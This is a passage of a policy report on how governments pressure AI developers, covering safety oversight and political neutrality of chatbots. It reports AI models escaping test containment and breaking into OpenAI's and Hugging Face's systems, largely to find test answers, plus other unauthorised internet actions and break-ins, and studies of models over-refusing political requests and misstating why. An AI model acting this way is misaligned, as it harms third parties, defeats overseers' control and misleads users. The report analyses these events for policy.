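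The scenario is plausible, particularly about researchers, because no law can force them to work hard. But nobody has tested the important step. The Pentagon never made Anthropic retrain Claude, and Anthropic survived both the blacklisting and the export ban well enough to prepare a stock market listing. The scenario also assumes that officials would recognise the damage in time to stop, although jhallard says they would not see the early slowdown.

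The Cairo Review's article expects control to tighten by steps while the companies stay private, which it calls soft nationalisation. It describes four stages:

1. The state gains visibility, through reports, testing and security requirements.
2. It attaches conditions to the riskiest uses, such as approved customers and limits on releasing weights.
3. It brings developers into its own operations, with classified projects and priority access to chips, power and models.
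4. It takes a company over, probably only in a crisis or after the earlier stages fail.

On this scale the United States has largely reached the first stage. It entered the second in June, when officials influenced who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, and parts of the third are in place. The article lists events that could speed up this progression, including a model that clearly crosses a dangerous threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence and a Chinese breakthrough. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning from Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs.

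China has even less need to seize its AI developers. It can already direct them through licences, government purchasing, access to computing power and party channels, and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make the companies useful.

The step-by-step account fits the events of 2026 better than the theory of restraint, but control has also loosened at times. Within weeks, the government lifted the bans and customer limits it had imposed in June. The September accord's terms were less demanding than what Anthropic had promised three months earlier, and a federal judge struck down one of the Pentagon's designations. But each crisis left lasting measures in place, which supports the idea of a ratchet. Anthropic kept its safety classifier and its commitments after the ban ended, and a standing testing framework followed the improvised limits on GPT-5.6.

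A state with several AI suppliers can punish one without losing much. If one developer pulled far ahead, the state would depend on it too heavily to risk losing it, and might try to control it for the same reason. The theory of restraint would then depend on whether officials believed jhallard's warning.

### Likely concessions by the end of 2027

The table gives rough chances that at least one leading developer will make a new concession of each kind between December 2026 and the end of 2027, and that the public will learn of it. These chances are judgements based on the record, not calculations. The China column covers Chinese developers. The figures for "Other large markets" are higher than they would be for a single country, because a concession in any one of India, Brazil, Indonesia, Japan or South Korea would count.

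| Demand | United States | European Union | China | Other large markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block clearly illegal output, such as sexual images of real people without consent | 90% | 90% | Over 95% | 90% |
| Change lawful answers about politics | 45% | 15% | Over 95% | 50% |
| Give access before release | Over 95% | 30% | Over 95% | 45% |
| Control accounts or report users | 85% | 65% | Over 95% | 85% |

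Illegal output gets high figures everywhere because companies can fix much of it without offending most customers, and few will defend it in public.

States differ most in how likely they are to win concessions on political answers. The US government has contract terms, a proposed consumer protection theory and hostile officials, but any change that became public would bring lawsuits and ridicule. The true chance of a concession is therefore higher than 45%, and much of the difference would be changes that never become public. European law is mostly aimed at illegal content and systemic risks, and American agencies can ask vendors what they changed for other governments, which makes a political concession to the EU awkward. Among the other large markets, India is the most likely to get one because of its three-hour takedown deadline and the weak position of foreign companies in its courts.

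American developers already cooperate on access before release, and the prediction should come true with the next major model. The EU exercises its powers mainly through documents and investigations, and a developer unsure of the rules can launch later in Europe. Japan and South Korea have AI safety institutes that could get voluntary access, probably with Washington's approval. India and Brazil have less to offer in return for access.

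In the United States, the account figures reflect demands for security limits on who may use the strongest models. Elsewhere they mostly reflect demands for age checks and reports to the police, which have wide public support after cases like Tumbler Ridge.

American developers have perhaps a 5% chance of conceding much to China itself, because they barely operate in its market. According to Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, Anthropic warns in its filing that Washington could restrict sales to customers linked to China and that Beijing could limit access to American models. A company that expects both governments to restrict this business has little reason to change its product for China.

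There is perhaps a 25% chance that another American order will take a publicly available model off sale by the end of 2027. Officials now see models earlier and know that the last ban hurt foreign customers' trust, but they have more to fear from each new model, and the June executive order does not stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter. There is about a 20% chance that the government will own a small stake in at least one frontier developer, since it already took one in the chipmaker Intel and Altman has raised the idea. The chance of a full takeover is around 3%, because it would probably take a disaster or a war, and the government can get most of what it wants without a takeover.

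## Effects on safety

American developers will very probably keep giving their government early access to new models, but this improves safety only if it uncovers problems. The best evidence that it can comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR is not a government body, so it can't demand documents or block a model, and it sees only what a company agrees to show it.

### What outsiders find

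On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside computer systems in three incidents during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find these cases. In August, assembling transcripts to share with METR led Anthropic to a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

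METR's reviewers also read Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which concluded that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

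The reviewers' reason matters more than their verdict. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the reassurance weakens with every stronger model.

For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. In all three reviews, METR found that Anthropic's evidence was weaker than its conclusions implied.

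Amodei has proposed that every frontier company, including his own, let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. The comparison with banks supports the objection, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A state could give evaluators access that the company can't withdraw.

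A state can also hold every company to the same standard. Suppose a month of extra testing saves a developer 20 million by preventing accidents. The testing costs 5 million if its rival also tests, but 50 million in lost customers if the rival doesn't, and the rival gains those 50 million. Each developer does better by skipping the test whatever the other does, although both would be 15 million better off if both tested than if neither did. A rule requiring both to test solves this, but only for companies within the state's reach. It wouldn't bind a Chinese developer whose model people can download.

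### The Hugging Face break-in

Third, people hope a state could stop a dangerous release, but the worst known accident of 2026 didn't involve a release.

Hugging Face is an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated computers where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's, largely to find answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next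 day. OpenAI later calculated that the monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The June executive order would not have helped, because it gives the government 30 days of access before a model goes to outside partners, and this model was never going to be shared with any. A state that wants to prevent such accidents has to look at training and internal tests, or at least require companies to report what goes wrong in them.

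AI incident reporting laws work poorly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the European duty may not cover a model that nobody has put on the EU market. OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face incident, but not about one in May in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages. Three of the four categories of reportable incident in California's law require physical harm to have occurred, so the law often won't cover a model that escapes its controls and attacks another company.

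### How an accident creates leverage

By 4 August, fifteen US state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve every record of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A coalition letter that month demanded that OpenAI stop the tests until it could show it was able to run them safely. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena under the state's consumer protection laws. California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misbehaviour by its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

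The FTC began its inquiry before the break-in, but the accident gave it much more to ask about. On 15 October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

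In the decision rule, an accident raises p, the chance that a refusal brings a sanction, because officials who punish the company look diligent and its usual defenders have less to say on its behalf.

Scandals have given governments more leverage over social platforms. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The FTC already had a 2012 order holding Facebook to its privacy promises, and in 2019 it used that order to obtain a $5 billion penalty and a new privacy committee on Facebook's board. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. Within three weeks Australia passed a law threatening companies with heavy fines if they didn't remove such footage quickly.

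OpenAI has a weaker defence than Facebook had, because its own product did the damage, while Facebook could blame a customer or a user. After the next accident, officials could use the promises in the White House Accord much as the FTC used its 2012 order against Facebook, though the promises have less legal force.

It is harder to tell what the attorneys general got. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and put its largest planned run on hold. It published its technical report two days after Alabama announced the subpoena. But on 24 July, before any of the letters, it had already promised that report, according to Fortune (2026). It also had strong reasons of its own to stop training models that had just broken into its research systems.

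### How leverage can reduce safety

Officials have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that no settled methods exist for testing whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to score well. If METR's specialists doubt that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk, an official who must decide over a weekend is mostly guessing. The June ban on two Anthropic models began with a disagreement of this kind about one jailbreak.

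Delays can also hurt the people a government is trying to protect. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its models' hacking abilities soon. If defenders would otherwise have had a six-month head start over attackers, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of it. Giving some defenders early access reduces the loss, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program is unlikely to be selected.

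Investigations can make companies less candid. Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI defines the incident partly by reference to the company's own blog post (Alabama Attorney General (2026)). OpenAI had little choice about publishing, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. But a company that finds a break-in nobody else has noticed could keep quiet, and it now knows that an honest account can become the basis of a subpoena. LawAI suggests shielding companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. That would weaken the deterrent against carelessness, though regulators could limit the protection to prompt and complete reports.

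The FTC is also investigating METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). An evaluator that expects to hand over its files to the government may write down less, and companies may share less with it.

Governments can also press a company to drop limits it set for itself, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, draws on that dispute in *From oversight to coercion* to argue that authoritarian governments often don't need to censor technology, because they can discredit the protections built into it. Once officials call a safeguard "woke", keeping it hurts a company politically, and removing it looks like a correction. Contracts then go to whoever gives up the most, which Gregory calls a prisoner's dilemma that the government deliberately keeps going. Companies still do careful safety work, but "safety"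 gradually comes to mean that the state can control the system, not that the system protects the public. He concludes that giving regulators more power over AI companies won't necessarily protect citizens.

The Pentagon dispute fits this account well, since OpenAI signed a contract within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites the closure of safety teams at OpenAI in 2024 and Microsoft in 2023, but both closures came before the present administration took office. The order against "woke AI" targets ideas about diversity and doesn't tell companies to drop safeguards against weapons or hacking. Competition can also weaken a company's limits without pressure from officials.

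### The case against leaving companies alone

One reply to Gregory is that companies answerable to nobody would be worse. Three days after admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI still wouldn't say when it would release the details. It also fired three safety employees, including its contact for the outside groups reviewing the incident, for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its procedures and its trust. That may be true, but the firings also mean that the company under review decides how much its reviewers learn.

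Anthropic has been more open, but its critics still have many complaints. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI safety policy, points out that it dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew that claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded the company could have handled the letter better but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly safety measures Anthropic had taken, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. Even so, a promise gives the public little protection if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

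Gregory's argument is strongest against giving officials discretion to punish a company without having to explain why. It is much weaker against giving them access or setting rules that a company can read in advance.

### A testing centre on $15 million

Access helps little if nobody has time to use it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of $15 million, about 18% of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. The $69 million shortfall is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's reported valuation.

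Money is only part of the difficulty. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that fewer than 1% of AI PhDs go into government and that officials had "sidelined" the centre.

An underfunded tester has to trust much of what companies tell it. Anthropic's wide search for break-ins passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review, and the centre couldn't repeat that work for one company, let alone five. Anthropic has promised to give the government staff and computing power, which would help but would also make the testers depend on a company they are supposed to judge. The National Security Agency has far more resources, but it also wants to use the models itself.

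Even a well-run tester can have accidents. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). More government testing means more places where a model without its usual safeguards can escape containment, so testers need to be as good at containment as the companies.

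### When access helps

Developers should be able to read the criteria before they build a model, including the severity scale and the evidence the government expects, but not the test questions. LawAI recommends defining reportable incidents as events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls. California's current law partly relies on a developer's judgement that catastrophic risk has "materially increased", a judgement that developers can easily avoid making.

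The testers also have to be competent enough to stand by a correct finding when a company disputes it, and to recognise a false alarm raised by a rival. Equal treatment means the same finding leads to the same consequence for every company. In June, Anthropic got a ban and OpenAI got a negotiated preview. That difference may have been justified, but the government published nothing that would let anyone check.

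A right of appeal needn't prevent emergency action. Officials could order a model offline at once, but the order would lapse unless they presented their evidence to a judge within a few days. This would be faster than Anthropic's leaked bill, which would make the government convince a court first, and it would still have spared Anthropic from negotiating for 18 days with its models offline.

Finally, whoever tests models for danger should have no say over their answers on contested subjects. The FTC doesn't meet this condition. It is demanding records about safety incidents while proposing to police how developers steer those answers, and its chairman helps lead the president's AI task force. A company trying to settle a safety investigation with the FTC therefore has a reason to please it on politics too.

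## Effects on political neutrality

A company that wanted to please the FTC on politics would first have to work out which answers the FTC counts as neutral. People use the word in at least three senses, and a developer can satisfy one while violating another:

- Even-handedness means treating political sides alike. A model that writes a limerick mocking one party's leader will also write one mocking the other's.
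- Accuracy means following the evidence, whichever side it helps.
- Consistency across countries means giving people the same answer to the same question wherever they live.

If the loser of an election claims to have won it, an even-handed model might give both candidates' claims equal space, while an accurate one would name the winner. If a country bans a true statement about its king, a developer can remove the statement only there, so that the model's answers differ between countries, or remove it everywhere and make everyone's answers less accurate. Even-handedness also depends on place, because political sides differ, so an account of gun laws that seems balanced in Texas would seem odd in Japan.

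### Flyers and limericks

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested whether models treat governments even-handedly. It put seven requests to ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest them. The other two were for an argument justifying violence against the leader or institution and a limerick endorsing that violence.

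The requests covered ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The Board chose four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and made every request five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia.

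The models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a rate of 45% for China alone. The Board tested the gap with a mixed model, a regression that gives each AI model, place and target its own baseline. The estimated odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with an uncertainty range from 2.75 to 27. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of only about 3.2 because they average over models that refused nothing. The range is wide largely because the Board had only ten places to compare.

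The averages hide big differences between models. These are the refusal rates for critical material from eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
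| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |

A model can treat groups equally and still restrict expression. GPT-5.2 was about as even-handed as Grok 4 Fast, but it refused nearly a quarter of the requests about each group.

Users couldn't have learned the pattern from the refusals. When Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make a flyer against Turkey's President Erdoğan, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It then made all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump.

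The models refused 41% of opinion questions for both restrictive and permissive places, and over 90% of requests involving violence. When they gave an opinion, the odds that they advised supporting the government were about eight times higher for permissive places, but the odds that they saw no good reason to protest were about 5.5 times higher for restrictive ones. A model with a simple bias towards authoritarian governments would have favoured them on both questions. The models' stated reasons suggest caution, since 57% of the answers against protesting in restrictive places mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception, as it answered 60 opinion questions about Chinese leaders and institutions and took the government's side every time. The opinion results are weaker evidence than the refusals because a few models that readily gave opinions account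 for much of them.

### Possible causes

The Board can't tell why the models behaved this way, and its study contains no evidence that a government made a request of any company. The Board lists bias in the training data, side effects of later training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, alone or in combination. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press asked several AI companies about the findings and got no immediate reply.

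Some of the results are hard to explain by concessions alone. If Google had agreed to protect the Thai king, both of its models should have refused to criticise him, but Gemini 3 Flash produced every flyer and limerick requested. Taiwan is a free society, but requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above that of at least one restrictive country. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places, a difference that no Taiwanese law explains. Its training data, or an instruction to be careful about conflicts, may have led the model to treat anything involving China's claim to Taiwan as sensitive.

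The wording of the flyer request also matters. The Board told the models, for example, that there was a protest in Thailand and asked for a flyer criticising the king. A reasonable person might assume that the user was in Thailand and could go to prison for handing it out. The Board worries that the models would be less likely to help demonstrators in Brisbane protest against China, but its prompt didn't describe a protest in Brisbane. The models refused the limerick request, which didn't mention a protest, less often. A clearer test would state that the user and the protest are both in Australia. If the models still refused, concern for the user's safety would be a poor explanation.

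The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* calls the findings a wake-up call "no matter the causes". That is reasonable from the perspective of users, who don't get the flyer whatever the cause, but a company needs to know the cause to choose the right remedy. It can reverse a concession by changing a policy, but it has to find a bias in its training data before correcting it.

### Models from China

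The case for state influence is stronger with Chinese models, because their developers must pass a political test before launch. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (February 2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese and five American models. They wrote 145 questions on Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. They generally asked each model every question 100 times.

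In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A false answer like that can do more harm than a refusal, because a reader who knows nothing about Liu has no reason to look further.

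Pan and Xu then asked the questions in English. Models refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Gaps in Chinese-language text probably don't explain all the refusals, since switching to English should then have removed most of them. A Canadian who uses a Chinese model in English still runs into restrictions that Chinese law requires.

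Two other comparisons support the idea that regulation plays a part. The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was the only one that predated China's 2023 rules. But it came out of a university, which may have made it more open, and one model is very little evidence. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they tested date from 2023. Still, China's rules require developers to make their models refuse certain questions, so regulation is a much better explanation here than for the Board's American models.

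### Influence without a demand

A state can also influence a model by publishing large amounts of text online, without asking the developer for anything. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens with Chinese state media.

Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset for training models, for long passages matching about 730,000 articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official study app. Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer can't remove most of this material by excluding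 official websites.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained the open model Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did nearly 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version with the most training on scripted articles said China was a democracy.

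Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models learn from, so the researchers looked for signs of the same effect in the models' answers. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers without knowing which was which, and 75% of the time they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance. The researchers also studied 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

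This last result is only a correlation, and people in a country may write about it more warmly for reasons unrelated to censorship. The training experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but it used a small model with little Chinese in its original data. The pattern also appears in newer models. When Messing, a co-author, repeated several of the tests on them, press freedom and pro-government answers had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) across 38 countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

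Waight and colleagues found that the language of a prompt strongly affects a model's answers, while Pan and Xu found that the model's origin matters more. The two studies measured different things, so their findings are compatible. State text in the training data can make an American model's answers in Chinese more favourable to Beijing without making it refuse to answer, whereas Chinese regulation makes a Chinese model refuse in any language.

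The decision rule from earlier in this report does not cover influence through training data, because the company never receives a demand that it could refuse. Tang reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots this way, but that they expect governments to try. It would be cheap, because state media are often free to read while many independent newspapers charge for access. A developer that collects only free text therefore gets a disproportionate amount of the state's version.

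### How a restriction crosses borders

When Meta geoblocks a post in Thailand, people in Australia can still read it. Restrictions on a model can also stay in one country, but only if the developer puts them in the right place:

| Restriction | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoblocked post | Readers in one country | Lift the block, and the post reappears |
| Instructions or filter in a national version | Users of that version | Edit the instructions or turn off the filter |
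| Filter applied everywhere | All users of the developer's service | Turn off the filter |
| Refusal trained into a shared model | Users everywhere, and customers of other companies' products that run on it | Retrain the model, though downloaded copies keep the refusal |
| Training on censored or state-written text | Users everywhere, especially in that language | Find the text or balance it with other sources, then train again |

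The Oversight Board turned off the cloud providers' extra filters before its tests, so the refusals it counted probably came from the models themselves. Such refusals are the most likely to spread to other companies' products. Pan and Xu mention concerns about GeoGPT, an assistant for geologists that runs on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They also asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao Zedong. A tourist using a travel app built on that model would not know why it failed.

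A geoblocked post still exists, so journalists can quote it and a court can order the platform to restore it. When a model declines to write a flyer, no text exists to restore or show to a judge. The user loses less in another way, because they can write the flyer unaided or try a model that refuses less. Switching models is much less of an option when the user's employer has chosen the model.

National versions therefore give up consistency between countries so that one government's restrictions don't reduce accuracy or even-handedness elsewhere. But they also make concessions easier, because a company that would never retrain its main model to please one ministry may be quite willing to edit the model's instructions for users in that country.

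### Can a government require neutrality?

In its draft statement on AI accuracy, which TechFreedom (2026) quotes, the FTC objects to "undisclosed ideological biases" that contradict a company's explicit or implicit claims of accuracy and neutrality. This objection is strongest when the claims are explicit. If a company advertises a neutral assistant and secretly trains it to favour one party, it has misled its customers, and they can't discover this from a single answer. The FTC could bring that case without its own theory of neutrality, by comparing the company's conduct with its promise.

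If every chatbot implicitly promises neutrality, even a company that has made no explicit promise must meet a standard, and someone has to write it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that nobody can, because there is no unaltered model to serve as a baseline. After its initial training, a model is bad at answering questions, and people have to decide which answers are better to turn it into a useful assistant. The groups compare asking whether a model is accurate overall to asking whether a search engine's algorithm is accurate. Single facts can be right or wrong, but a search engine has no single correct ranking.

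Groups that object to the FTC's proposal also warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on vaccines or climate science. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court wrote that striking a fair balance among private speakers was "no job for government". The groups accept that the government may choose neutrality terms for models it buys, so their objection doesn't fully apply to the "woke AI" order.

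Supporters reply that the bias already exists and the public can't see it. The America First Legal Foundation, a conservative group, told the FTC that reasonable consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to take "overwhelmingly liberal positions", according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. But most of the more than 300 comments were critical, including some from groups that usually favour the administration. CyberScoop found that the draft's footnotes cite Anthropic more than half a dozen times, often as an example of bias, but the draft never mentions Elon Musk's admitted interventions in Grok's answers. Because the FTC hasn't defined bias, it could easily find it mainly in the companies it dislikes.

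The FTC objects when a US state such as Colorado puts this sort of pressure on AI companies, and the FTC's critics make the same complaint about its own proposal.

A government could avoid judging what is true by requiring only even-handedness and testing for it with matched requests, as the Board did. But officials would still have to decide which requests match. The Board treated flyers against King Charles and the Thai king as equivalent, but a developer worried about its users' safety might reasonably disagree. The three groups would also object that a developer has a right to build a model with a point of view. A government can enforce a company's own promises and write specifications for its own purchases, but if it demands neutrality from everyone, it has to make a political choice between competing meanings of neutrality.

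Calvert contrasts the FTC's mostly hypothetical examples with the Board's data. The FTC's theory could cover the Board's concern, because an American company that secretly trained its model to protect a foreign king from criticism would be steering users towards an aim they hadn't chosen and wouldn't expect.

### Would disclosure help?

The FTC and the Board both think that users should know when something other than their request has shaped an answer. The Board wants companies to disclose government pressure in particular. It asks AI developers to:

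- publish and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to use
- publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law
- tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure, formal or informal, has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and name the country and the restriction
- look for restrictive laws that their models have absorbed by accident, and correct the effect
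- pass this information on to the businesses and governments that build on their models

The Board points to platforms as a precedent, and their record is mixed. Transparency reports let outsiders see that X was obeying more removal demands after its sale, but they didn't prevent the rise. The company also stopped publishing the reports for a time after the sale, which shows how easily a company can abandon voluntary reporting. The Board has asked Meta to publish the removals it makes under its own rules after an official reports content, which its counts leave out. Notices to users have worked better. The Board reports that Meta followed its recommendation in 2024 and began telling users when a removal followed a government request, and that Meta published evidence that the notices reached people.

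The platform reports are much better at informing public debate than at making companies refuse demands. AI developers will find it harder to produce good information, because one demand can affect millions of answers, so a count of demands would mean little. A useful entry would name the government, the subject, the part of the system the company changed and the countries where the change applies. An entry such as "A ministry asked us to decline questions about the monarchy, and we changed the instructions for users in that country only" would be more informative than any compliance rate.

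Notices to users about refusals have to come from the developer's records, because a model's own account of why it refused is unreliable, as the flyers against Erdoğan and Trump showed. OpenAI's promise to label omissions in national versions of ChatGPT could work this way, because OpenAI knows which restrictions it added. But the company can't label a refusal that nobody intended, and it has no government demand to report when a model repeats state media from its training data.

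Outsiders can find some of these cases themselves because anyone can ask a model the same question again, whereas a deleted post is no longer there to examine. The Board made its 14,000 requests through ordinary commercial services, without special access from any developer. Researchers could repeat the test on each new model and in several languages to detect when a model starts treating one government differently from the rest. If the developer had published the demands it received, researchers could also check whether one of them came just before the change.
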